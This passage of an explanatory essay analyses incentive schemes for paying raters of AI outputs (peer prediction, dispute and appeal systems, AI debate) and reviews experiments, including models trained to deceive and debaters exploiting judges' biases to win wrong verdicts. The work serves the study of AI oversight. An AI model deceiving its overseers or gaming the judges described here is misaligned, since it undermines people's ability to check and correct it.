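The students had a financial stake in the outcome, which a neutral rater may not have. The first part is therefore a better guide to neutral raters, and majority payments worked perfectly there. But the true face was easy to see, and no other answer stood out. A rater comparing two chemistry answers has to work to find the better one but can easily see which is longer, so paying for agreement might lead raters to choose the longer one.

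### Paying for information about other raters

Peer prediction is meant to fix this by scoring a report on its statistical relation to other people's reports. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the first such rule in 2005. To see the problem it addresses, suppose two raters check 100 AI answers for a safety fault that is easy to miss. Both flag the same four answers, each flags six that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 84.

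A rater who has found a fault knows that her partner has only a 40% chance of flagging it too. If the buyer pays for agreement, she can expect to earn more by not reporting it. Paying for agreement encourages honest reports only when a rater's own finding is also her partner's most likely finding, which is not the case for rare faults.

Under the 2005 rule, the buyer uses a rater's report on an answer to forecast whether her partner flagged it. If she flags the answer, the forecast is a 40% chance. If she passes it, the forecast is about 7%, since her partner flagged six of the 90 answers she passed. The buyer pays her according to the forecast's accuracy. Suppose the penalty is the square of the forecast's error. A rater who has found a fault expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports it and 0.35 if she hides it, so she earns more on average by reporting it, even though her partner will probably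 disagree.

To calculate those forecasts, the buyer has to know the 40% and the 7% in advance. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the limitation that later rules were designed to remove. It is severe here because the figures depend on the raters' skill, which the buyer is trying to find out.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate the underlying idea with a puzzle in the talk slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). How many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is four, because travelling around a circle adds one turn to the ratio of the radii. Most people say three, and the person who set the question for the American SAT exam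 in 1982 also got it wrong.

Someone who knows that the answer is four can usually also predict that most people will say three. Someone who says three is unlikely to expect many fours. Prelec's rule uses this difference by rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share who gave it ÷ average predicted share).

The average is a geometric mean, and people also earn more for accurate predictions. Suppose 25% of a crowd answers four and predicts that 20% will give that answer, while the other 75% answers three and predicts that only 5% will answer four. The average prediction for four is about 7%, so four is three and a half times as common as predicted and scores well. The average prediction for three is 91%, but only 75% give that answer, so its score is negative.

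Unlike majority payments, this rule can reward an expert who is outnumbered three to one. But it depends on experts knowing the common mistake. A chemist who doesn't realise that other raters favour long answers will predict that they agree with her, and her correct answer may no longer be surprisingly common. Prelec's original version also needs an unlimited number of respondents to guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium, although later versions work with small groups.

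Simpler rules based on the same idea can backfire. Qiu and colleagues consider a rule that pays people for predicting others well and for being hard to predict. Under this rule, the best strategy is to make honest predictions but answer the question itself at random.

### Subtracting agreement that would happen anyway

Other rules need only the ratings themselves, provided that each rater handles several items. The best known is correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues introduced in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). With two possible reports, the calculation works like this:

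1. Take an answer that both raters judged, and give the first rater one point if their reports match.
2. Take a different answer that the second rater judged, and subtract one point if the first rater's original report matches that.
3. Repeat with other answers and average the results.

The second step measures how often the two raters would match by chance. With more than two possible reports, the rule counts as a match any pair of reports that occur together more often than they would by chance. The table shows the rule applied to the safety example, where each rater honestly flags 10% of the answers.

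| What the raters do | Matches on the same answer | Matches on different answers | Score, in points per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report what they find | 88% | 82% | 6 |
| One passes everything, the other is honest | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| One flags a random tenth, the other is honest | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Both pass everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of what they find | 88% | 82% | 6 |
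| Both flag the tenth of answers that contain a certain word | 100% | 82% | 18 |

Paying for plain agreement would give a rater more for passing every output than for rating honestly. Correlated agreement removes that incentive, because a rater who makes no effort earns nothing on average. Raters who all reverse their verdicts, passing bad outputs and failing good ones, would still score the same as honest raters. Shnayder and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter in practice, because raters would have to coordinate and would gain nothing by it.

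The last row is more troubling because raters who flag a word score three times as much as honest raters for far less work. The rule measures whether their reports share information about each answer, but not whether that information concerns safety.

### Tests with people

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which participants repeatedly played a game in real time. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, the researchers recruited players on Mechanical Turk, explained the general mechanism without the mathematics, and showed them what each combination of reports would earn. Players soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid better, and they were less honest than people who had no financial reason to be truthful.

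The comparison favours fixed pay in one respect. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) that players only had to pass on a signal the game had shown them, which took almost no effort. A rater on fixed pay who has to study an answer for ten minutes can skip the work and still be paid. Nobody had told the players that honesty was an equilibrium either, though a real buyer would have every reason to tell raters this.

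The rest of the evidence is mixed. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) contrasts *Trick or Treat* with three studies in which people did report truthfully. These experiments tested whether people would report what they knew or saw. A buyer of expert ratings also needs to know whether the payments changed who took the job.

### Why occasional checks can do better

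Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also gave a general argument against peer prediction, using the example of students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length, formatting and grammar. Glancing takes almost no effort, and everyone who glances sees the same thing. Unless the buyer knows in advance how the useful information is distributed, no payment rule based only on reports can distinguish careful grading from glancing. The researchers proved that for any such rule, there are settings in which every student earns more when all of them grade at a glance.

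The obvious remedy is to have a trusted grader check some essays. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved, under fairly natural assumptions, that a buyer who pays a flat rate for unchecked essays needs no more checks than one who uses peer prediction, and usually fewer, even though peer prediction extracts some information from the unchecked essays. Their result holds for all the rules they examined that work without such advance knowledge.

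The chemistry terms show why. Suppose length is unrelated to which answer is better, and all the other raters pick the longer one. On average, an expert gains $5.50 on a checked rating if she does the work and loses $5 if she picks the longer answer. If unchecked ratings earn a flat fee, that $10.50 difference covers her $3 of effort once the buyer checks 29% of ratings.

Suppose the buyer settles each unchecked rating by comparing it with one other rater's. A rater who judges by length, as the others do, is certain to earn $10. An expert who does the work matches the others only half the time and loses $5 on average, so she ends up $15 worse off on each unchecked rating. While the others judge by length, the buyer has to check 71% of ratings before honest work earns her more. If all the raters switched to honest work together, checking 59% would be enough to make it more profitable for them.

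A buyer of ratings wants bluffers to leave, which students in a class can't do. To achieve this, the buyer has to check at least a third of ratings, because with fewer checks, any flat fee high enough to keep the expert also makes bluffing profitable. The argument also assumes the worst case for low-effort cues, in which every rater sees exactly the same one. It treats payments as free, like grades or badges, so it counts only the cost of checks.

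*Deep Bayesian Trust* (2018) describes a way to pay many workers while checking only a few against known answers. In a simulation, the buyer gave 30 known-answer tasks to each of five workers, then used those workers as the reference for 25 more, who served as the reference for 125, and so on for four rounds, paying 780 workers in total. Because the chain starts from known answers, the scheme penalises workers who invert their reports, who could earn as much as honest workers under earlier peer-based rules. The scheme can't be used in a field where nobody on the buyer's side can supply those first answers.

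### Skill, effort and the score

Yuqing Kong observes in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) that any peer-prediction payment can also serve as a quality score, since raters with better information should earn more on average. A buyer who wants to find experts may find this score more useful than the incentive the payment provides.

In the chemistry example, suppose raters make mistakes independently and each answer is equally likely to be the better one. If a rater is right with probability a and her peer with probability b, correlated agreement gives her an average score of

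(2a − 1)(2b − 1) ÷ 2.

Peer scores are less informative when more of the peers are bluffers. An expert whose peers are all experts scores 24.5 points per 100, and a bluffer with the same peers scores 3.5. If only one peer in five is an expert, the scores drop to 7.7 and 1.1. By the 5% standard used earlier, the buyer needs about 54 ratings per person to tell experts from bluffers in the first pool and about 610 in the second, compared with 22 when a perfect check is available.

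A low score can come from low effort or low skill. An expert who does the work on half the items and tosses a coin on the rest is right 67.5% of the time. A diligent rater of middling skill may be right just as often, and the two will get the same average score. The buyer could raise the bonus and see whose score improves, since only the expert can try harder.

A high score can also be misleading. In the pool where ordinary raters pick the longer answer 80% of the time, a rater who always picks the longer answer scores 30 points, while the expert scores 8.4.

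Zhang and colleagues compared peer-prediction rules by their sensitivity, meaning how strongly the score responds to a change in effort relative to its random variation. One rule they considered, the peer truth serum, pays more for agreement on rare reports. In the safety example, a match on "fault" earns 10 and a match on "no fault" earns about 1.1. Honest reporting earns the most on average, but a rater who flags everything gets the top payment on 10% of answers instead of 4%. If the buyer gives a bonus only for very high scores, flagging everything may be worth the lower average.

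Their own rule, enforced agreement, fixes the number of flags in advance. If the buyer expects ten flags per 100 answers and a rater submits none, the software changes ten of her passes to flags at random, then pays her for agreement. She averages 82 matches, compared with 88 for an honest rater. For questions with two possible reports, the rule guarantees that a truthful rater has the best chance of reaching any given score, provided a report is more likely when her peer has made the same one. In tests with statistics from two real datasets, this rule was usually the most sensitive of those that kept the guarantee, but the peer truth serum did better where the two reports were almost equally common.

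The researchers simulated a rater who works on some share of the questions and guesses on the rest, and they varied that share, so sensitivity measures how well a rule detects shirking. They did not test raters who work on every question and still get many wrong, which limits the study's use for selecting experts.

### Ranking AI models without an answer key

The most ambitious recent test used AI models in place of people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) asked several models the same question and had a separate model, the predictor, estimate how likely each answer was. The predictor made the estimate twice, once from the question alone and once after reading another model's answer. A model's score is the average rise in log-probability that its answer produces:

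score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

A model that understands a problem can help the predictor anticipate both the right answer and common mistakes, but a confused model can't help it anticipate a correct solution. The theory assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another. Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty remains nearly optimal without that assumption if the group of models is large and varied enough.

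They tested it on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, using the correct answers only to evaluate the results. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 generally ranked from largest to smallest, as expected, although the predictor was smaller than any of them. The link between score and accuracy varied widely by field.

| Field | Correlation between average score and average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
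| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

These figures compare averages over whole topics, and the link was much weaker for single answers. Correctness had a correlation of 0.19 with the best predictor's scores and −0.16 with the largest predictor's. The researchers note that such correlations tend to be low when one of the two variables has only two values, here right or wrong. Still, a buyer shouldn't take a rater's stake based on one such score.

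The method did best at catching deliberate deception by models much larger than the predictor. When the researchers asked a small model to judge the answers directly, it did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, but peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. Their explanation is that a weak predictor can't solve the problem alone, so it relies heavily on what it reads, and a misleading answer does more damage to its forecasts. They also trained a model to deceive and then retrained it with peer-prediction scores from a tiny predictor, which restored most of its lost accuracy.

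As with majority voting, the make-up of the group matters. When at least two of the four models in a group were deceptive, a predictor almost as large as the models scored the deceptive ones higher than the honest ones. A much smaller predictor was more reliable, but its results became inconsistent when three of the four were deceptive.

The ranking of Llama models by size is better evidence about competence than the deception tests are, because a deceptive model may know the right answer and hide it, while a bluffer does not know it. A laboratory could apply the method to human raters by scoring their written justifications, but in a field like general knowledge it might promote the wrong people. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. A laboratory would have to repeat that test in every field where it buys ratings.

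## Letting others dispute a rating

A buyer who can't score every rating can accept ratings by default and examine only those that somebody contests. Engineers use this approach in optimistic rollups, services that process transactions away from a main blockchain and post the results to it. A posted result stands unless someone proves it wrong in time. For ratings, the procedure would work like this:

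1. The rater submits a rating, and her stake stays locked for a fixed period, the challenge window.
2. Anyone who thinks the rating is wrong can dispute it during the window by depositing a bond.
3. A judge, who may be one person or a panel, hears both sides and rules.
4. If the challenge succeeds, the rater loses her stake, and the challenger gets the bond back with a reward taken from the stake. If it fails, the challenger loses the bond.
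5. The loser can appeal to a larger or better-qualified panel by putting up more money.
6. A final authority ends the dispute. It may be the buyer, the largest panel or, in some systems, a vote of everyone who holds the token.

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a dispute process for work done by AI agents, with an escalation path that also penalises judges who rule wrongly. They argue that results will be correct where "exposing error is cheaper than committing it". This condition often holds in a rollup, because the judge is a program that can rerun the disputed calculation, but a judge of chemistry ratings has no calculation to rerun.

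### When a challenge pays

Suppose a successful challenger earns $20 and an unsuccessful one loses a $20 bond. Someone who has already studied a rating should dispute it if the chance of winning is above one-half. In general, the chance must exceed bond ÷ (bond + reward), the same formula as a rater's break-even accuracy. The bond also stops people from disputing every rating without reading it. If 15% of ratings are wrong, the judge is perfect and the reward is still $20, doing so loses money on average once the bond exceeds $3.53.

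Studying a rating costs time as well. If it takes $5 worth of effort and always reveals the truth, a checker gains on average only when

share of ratings that are wrong × $20 > $5,

so more than 25% of ratings have to be wrong. In a pool made up entirely of the chemistry example's experts, only 15% are. A checker would earn an average of $3 for $5 of work, so nobody checks.

Bluffers can then return, since an unchecked bluffer always keeps the $10 fee. As they join, the error rate rises. It reaches 25% when they make up a third of the pool, and checking becomes profitable again. If checkers examine more than about 74% of ratings, bluffing loses money and bluffers start to leave, which soon makes checking unprofitable. The share of bluffers therefore hovers around a third.

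Real checkers also make mistakes, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a checker is right 85% of the time, independently of the rater, and disputes every rating she disagrees with. When two equally skilled people disagree about which of two answers is better, each is right half the time, so she gains nothing by disputing experts at even stakes. If the bond is $20 and checking takes $5 of effort, checking pays only when more than 40% of ratings are wrong, at which point five raters in six are bluffers.

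*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) also notes that a cheat could use a second account to challenge his own false claim and recover his deposit as the reward. In practice, the system therefore pays the challenger only part of the deposit and destroys the rest. If it destroyed half of the $20 stake, checking would be profitable only when more than half of all ratings were wrong. Bluffers are wrong 45% of the time, so nobody would check ratings even if every rater were a bluffer.

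### Why a bigger reward doesn't produce more checking

Mamageishvili and Felten modelled one party who asserts a result, which may be false, and another who decides whether to check it. If the checker always checks, the first party never cheats and the checking is wasted. If the checker never checks, cheating is free. In equilibrium both have to act at random, and the share of false claims is

cost of checking ÷ (reward for finding a false claim + the checker's own loss if one gets through).

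*opML* (2024), which describes a way to verify AI computations on a blockchain, derives the same formula. The forum post *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* summarises the difficulty as "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police."

Raising the reward makes false claims rarer, but it doesn't make the checker work more often, because there is less to find. In the model, a bigger reward also means a bigger deposit for the cheat to lose, so less checking is enough to deter him. Adding checkers doesn't change the chance that at least one of them checks, because each relies on the others. In the paper's numerical example, going from one checker to twelve makes false claims almost four times as common.

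Based on the formula, one remedy is to make checkers share the loss. If a checker lost $20 for every wrong rating she missed, checking would pay once 12.5% of ratings were wrong, which is below the experts' error rate. But she could only be charged if someone discovered the error. The theft is obvious when a false claim lets someone empty a rollup, but a wrong verdict on two chemistry answers can stay hidden for years.

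### Planted errors and paid audits

The buyer can give checkers a reason to keep checking by planting wrong ratings for them to find. Mamageishvili and Felten show that checkers will always check if the designer posts false claims often enough. In the all-expert pool, about 12% of the items would have to be planted errors to bring the total share of wrong ratings to 25%. No rater loses a stake when a planted error is found, so the buyer must pay the checkers who find them, which costs about $2.70 per genuine rating. The buyer also needs questions with known answers, and it can reuse them by submitting the wrong verdict under an ordinary-looking rater name.

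A reward above $33.33 could work without planted errors, because checking would be profitable even when only 15% of ratings are wrong. If the reward comes from the rater's stake, the stake must also exceed $33.33, which is just below the $36.67 at which the expert leaves. If the buyer adds its own money to the reward, a rater and a challenger can cheat together. With a $20 stake and a $40 reward, they gain $20 each time the rater submits a bad rating and the challenger exposes it.

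Paid audits reward checkers for doing the check, even if they find no error. In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, checkers must sometimes post their own result, and they have to do the full calculation to find out when. In *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025), the software picks a checker at random, who must submit two numbers that only someone who had processed the latest transactions would know, or pay a penalty for not answering in time. Lee calculates that testing in under 1% of rounds, with penalties below $1,000, can be enough to keep all the checkers attentive.

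Lee's test relies on every honest checker getting the same numbers. Two chemistry experts who are each right 85% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree on only about 75% of items. A buyer who penalised a checker for disagreeing with another expert would penalise honest work about a quarter of the time. It would be safer to pay checkers a flat fee for each audit and plant errors to confirm that they are reading.

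At $5 an audit, checking one rating in five costs the buyer $1 per rating. But with a $20 stake, a bluffer still makes money because four in five of his mistakes go unnoticed. The buyer would have to raise the stake above $101 to make bluffing unprofitable. At that stake, the expert would still make money on average if the audits were perfect and she could afford the deposit.

### Appeals, and splitting the system

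Appeals give a party who lost unfairly another chance, and their rising cost discourages people from appealing out of stubbornness. Suppose a panel of three rules against a rater, who stands to lose her $20 stake and $10 fee. As in Kleros, each appeal goes to a panel with twice as many jurors as the previous one, plus one. She would pay each new juror $10 and, if she won, get back everything she had lost or paid.

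| Appeal to a panel of | Cost of this appeal | Total paid for appeals | Chance of winning that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $70 | $70 | 70% |
| 15 | $150 | $220 | 60% |
| 31 | $310 | $530 | 55% |

Few experts would risk $70 to recover $30. But once a rater has started appealing, each further appeal is worth making at a lower chance of success, because a win also recovers what she spent on the earlier ones. These deposits discourage small, justified appeals more than they discourage people with a lot to gain. For someone who would earn an extra $1,000 elsewhere from a favourable ruling, the first appeal is worth making with only a 6% chance of winning.

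An attacker may control the final appeal panel. On a blockchain, the losing side can then fork the system, which means copying it and continuing from a version in which the ruling went the other way. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a proposal written for Kleros, describes how token holders could decide when to fork. Each holder votes on the case and states the smallest share of all tokens that would have to join a fork before they would join too.

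For example, suppose holders of 40% of tokens oppose a ruling. Holders of 10% would join a fork of at least 15%, holders of another 15% would join one of at least 20%, and holders of the remaining 15% would join only one of at least 45%. The last group's threshold is higher than 40%, so the software keeps that group on the main branch. The other two groups together hold 25%, which meets both their thresholds, so they fork.

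A fork can protect honest holders from an attacker who has bought most of the tokens, because users may follow the honest holders and leave the attacker with tokens that few people want. It can't recover money, since the main branch still settles payments under existing contracts, and it can't retrain a model that has already learned from the bad ratings. Honest people are also expected to disagree on hard cases, so the proposal sets thresholds so that not every such disagreement causes a fork.

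One participant in the discussion objected that voters would simply follow the majority. The proposer replied that a branch known for unjust rulings would lose customers and the fees that give its token value. This depends on customers recognising a bad ruling. A laboratory that can't tell whether its chemistry ratings are right wouldn't know which branch to hire from.

The author also considered an older idea in which every decision creates a fork and traders show which version they believe by what they pay for its tokens. The author rejected it because traders would have to study most of the recent cases themselves, which is the work a dispute system is supposed to avoid.

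### Betting on what a judge would conclude

Paul Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (written in 2014 and posted on LessWrong in 2020) describes a way to learn from a judge without making her hear every case. In his example, Alice and Bob know a lot about the minimum wage and disagree about whether raising it is a cost-effective way to fight poverty. Judy, the judge, knows less and has little time. Christiano first assumes that she could decide correctly if she thought about it long enough.

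Judy asks each of them to bet $100 on which side she would take after hearing the arguments. If one refuses, she can treat the matter as settled and save her time. If both accept, she can hear them out. They can also bet at uneven odds, so she can see how confident each side is. Because the bets are on what Judy would believe, nobody has to establish the facts independently.

Both sides may be overconfident. Suppose each thinks they have a two-thirds chance of persuading Judy, and so will risk $200 to win $100. If Judy takes both bets, she collects $200 from the loser and pays the winner $100, whatever she decides. She earns $100 for listening and has no financial reason to favour either side. At very small stakes, both sides will usually bet just to get her attention, so she keeps raising the stakes until either they accept nearly the same odds, which she can use as an estimate, or the gap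 between their odds earns her enough to pay for her time.

Repeating this for parts of the argument produces a larger saving. Bob might claim that one study's analysis is too flawed to rely on, and Alice might offer a summary she considers fairer. They bet on which version Judy would find more helpful in the context of the main argument. That dispute can produce smaller disputes, which they settle in the same way. Judy can then use market odds on many points she never examined. She has to read each claim as she would have read it at the start, so nobody can win by revealing afterwards that an ordinary word had a technical meaning.

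Christiano's example is a dispute over the number of trees in North America. If one side lies about the total, the other asks for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. At least one of those figures must be wrong, so they divide that area again, and eventually they are arguing about a single hill where someone can count the trees. A liar who foresees this shouldn't bet much on the original lie. If both sides are honest but have different evidence, they have a reason to share it or consult someone before they bet, because Judy profits from any gap between their odds.

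Judy can give each side a budget of attention points to bet instead of money, each worth perhaps a minute of her time. A side that runs out can make no more claims. To stop luck from deciding the argument, Christiano suggests that with N similar claims, no bet should exceed about 1/√N of the total pool. With 100 claims and 60 minutes, that allows six minutes per claim. The bets could then total up to 600 minutes, though Judy has agreed to spend only 60 minutes listening. When each claim rests on further disputes, the time saved can grow exponentially.

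The commenter cousin_it objected that the odds would depend on whether Alice or Bob was richer and so more willing to take risks. Christiano replied that the scheme works if someone on the right side is willing to risk as much as Judy's time is worth. If nobody is, she has to risk her own time by handing out attention points. Equal budgets remove the advantage of wealth if one person can't collect several under different names.

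The same commenter also pointed out that on questions with more than two answers, Alice and Bob might both want to mislead Judy, which would be especially dangerous if they were AI systems. Christiano agreed that the scheme needs at least one expert who argues for the truth, and that it is less likely to have one by chance when there are more answers than experts. He is relying on enough experts wanting to argue for the truth because it is true. A buyer of ratings can make it more likely that someone argues for the truth by letting anyone join the dispute, but then needs enough people willing to check.

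Another commenter doubted that the odds would reflect people's beliefs. Someone who is 99% sure might refuse to bet at 80 to 1, because the other side's willingness to bet is a reason to suspect a mistake. Even if the odds were accurate, they would only predict Judy's verdict, so an expert who knows that Judy will be fooled should bet on the wrong answer.

### Does argument help a non-expert find the truth?

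Researchers have tested this directly, mostly because of debate, a proposal for supervising AI. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for opposing answers while a human decides who is right. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, and the dispute procedure depends on the same assumption.

The first clear success used human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), each judge received difficult questions about science fiction stories, with one right and one wrong answer to each, but couldn't read the stories. Two debaters who could read the story each defended one answer and quoted short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge asked questions and decided when to end the debate. In the comparison condition, the judge heard from a single adviser,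 who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

The 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, completed 413 sessions. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% of the time after hearing one human adviser. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges in 40% of cases. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with one adviser, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

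Many of the mistakes in human debates looked avoidable. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. A quarter came from judges who stopped after one round. The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 debates they heard. But these judges had no prior opinion about the stories, while people who judge scientific or medical answers often have opinions about the subject already.

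In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease before and after questioning AI systems that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell slightly to 60.0% with a single AI adviser. Mainstream judges were 15 percentage points more accurate with debate than with the adviser. The difference for sceptics was under 5 points and could have been due to chance.

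Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reported a less encouraging result in *Confirmation bias*. They asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could talk to an AI model that they knew was usually right, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They would have done as well by accepting the model's own answer, which was right 75% of the time. But the arguments helped on questions the model got wrong.

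The researchers told half the participants about a £6 bonus for questioning the model in ways that would help another AI answer correctly, but this made no significant difference. In a second study, people who did online research became more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. Judges who look things up before ruling on a dispute could also become more confident in wrong answers.

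*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. It had 507 participants and covered topics that few non-specialists know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short turns. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned one adviser.

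The next table puts these results into the earlier formula for an unreliable check. It shows how much of the 30-point gap between the chemistry expert and the bluffer would remain if such a judge ruled on every rating.

| Study | Right after hearing both sides | Right in the comparison group | Points of the gap left after hearing both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% | 20 |
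| Recchia and colleagues | 73% | 69% | 14 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% | 60% | 12 |
| Carro and colleagues, single judge | 58% | 49% | 5 |

The studies can't be strictly ranked because their questions differed too much. But judges did best when they could rely on quotations that the software had verified, and those quotations probably helped. The judges in the last study could rely only on what the debaters told them, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having outside experts verify them.

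Combining several judges' verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident verdicts, groups were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting the judges discuss the case didn't improve accuracy further. A buyer who can't find an expert judge should collect several separate verdicts, with a confidence rating for each.

Using an AI model as the judge is cheaper but less predictable. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been due to chance. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained AI models with an AI judge and found that a rebuttal turn can partly make up for a weak judge. When the first debater had a second turn to answer the critic, its training under a weakened judge worked almost as well as training under a stronger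 judge without that turn. Raters should probably also be able to reply when someone challenges their ratings.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found that debate improved verdicts only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A dispute over a rating therefore does little to help a non-expert judge if neither side knows the right answer.

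### Judges who make predictable mistakes

More judges or more appeals could average out a judge's random mistakes, but mistakes that debaters can predict are more dangerous. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one of 68 AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or emphasize a particular first impression. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

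The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Each of the four techniques seemed to move verdicts by 7 to 11 points, but none of these individual effects was statistically significant. The researchers kept only speeches that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average piece of jargon would probably have less effect. A real debater could do the same by testing drafts on AI models before submitting one.

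A bluffer can also have AI write his case, and it may well sound more convincing than one an expert writes herself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI models shifted people's views on British policy 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 5.6 points further than the best persuaders from a four-round tournament among such people. The study covered only questions of opinion, so it can't show whether AI would persuade a judge to accept a false answer about chemistry.

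Random assignment doesn't protect against a predictable judge, because challengers choose what to dispute. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that the longer answer is better 70% of the time, and that the judge is biased towards longer answers. The judge always picks the longer answer when it is better, and still picks it 60% of the time when the shorter one is better. A challenger can then dispute every rating that favours the shorter answer without reading either answer.

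The expert, who is right 85% of the time regardless of length, picks the shorter answer on 36% of items. A challenger who disputes those ratings wins 72% of the time and, with a $20 reward and a $20 bond, makes an average of $8.67 per dispute, so there are plenty of challengers. They drive out the expert, who keeps her stake on only 74% of her ratings and loses 74 cents per rating after counting her effort. A rater who always picks the longer answer never faces a challenge and makes $10 every time.

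A buyer can look for such weaknesses by giving judges staged disputes with known answers, in which the better answer is sometimes the shorter or plainer one. Carro and colleagues cite work that recommends juries with varied members, since people with different habits of judgement are less likely to share the same weakness. Their experiments with AI judges gave this some support. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, members in the minority tended to move towards the majority view, whether or not it was right. Discussion improved accuracy only in a mixed panel of seven.

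### When the final judge knows less than the rater

Suppose the last judge in the chain is right 75% of the time, more often than most judges in these experiments, and makes mistakes independently of the rater. When this judge disagrees with an expert who is right 85% of the time, the expert is right in 65% of cases. When the judge disagrees with a bluffer, the bluffer is right in only 29%. Letting this judge decide disputes therefore improves bluffers' ratings but makes experts' ratings worse. The buyer can't apply a different rule to each group without already knowing which raters are experts.

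One response is to let a rating stand unless the judge is very sure. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the expert's, overturning the expert's ratings does more good than harm only when such confident verdicts are right more than 85% of the time. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, slightly above that threshold. In Carro and colleagues' study, the most confident 28% of verdicts were right only 75% of the time. A strict standard also protects bluffers, because their mistakes stand unless the challenger can make them obvious.

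A non-expert judge is most useful for faults that are hard to find but easy to confirm. A challenger might show that an answer cites a paper that doesn't exist, that its code fails on a simple input, or that two of its steps contradict each other. The judge can check each of these without knowing the subject, so only the challenger needs the skill to find the fault. For disputes that depend on expert judgement, such as which of two plausible reactions would give a better yield, the buyer needs a final judge who knows at least as much as the rater, and has to identify that person without relying on the dispute itself.

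## Testing the design against participants who can afford to lose

A stake works by giving a rater who keeps losing a reason to leave. But a rater may also earn money elsewhere when a particular rating is accepted. For example, a developer might pay him to favour its model over a rival's, or he might want a model to learn to recommend a product he sells. As long as this outside gain exceeds his losses, losing stakes gives him no reason to leave.

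### What wrong ratings cost to buy

Under the chemistry terms, a bluffer loses an average of $3.50 per rating, so 10,000 ratings cost him $35,000. He keeps rating as long as he gains more than $3.50 per rating from outside the scheme. He can budget accurately because luck evens out over so many ratings. In 19 cases out of 20, his total loss will be within $3,000 of $35,000. If he rates 20 answers a day and each one settles immediately, a bankroll of $1,000 lasts about two weeks and $35,000 lasts 500 days.

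A bluffer can do damage because real buyers check only some ratings, or check them badly. A buyer who could always find the right answer would correct every wrong rating. Suppose the buyer audits one rating in five with perfect accuracy and sets the stake at $120, which is high enough to make bluffing unprofitable. The bluffer then loses an average of $1.70 per rating. Over 10,000 ratings, he loses $17,000 and gets 4,500 wrong. The audits catch 900 of those, so the 3,600 wrong ratings that survive cost him an average of $4.72 each.

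Influencing a particular result can cost even less. Suppose the buyer uses 10,000 ratings to compare two equally good models, and a rater who does a tenth of the work always picks the same developer's answer. He is right half the time, so on these terms he loses an average of $3 a rating, or $3,000 in all. About 400 of his wrong ratings remain after the audits, and the model he favours wins by 54% to 46%. The developer could profit from covering his $3,000 loss if that lead helped it sell a large contract.

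### Why the expert leaves first

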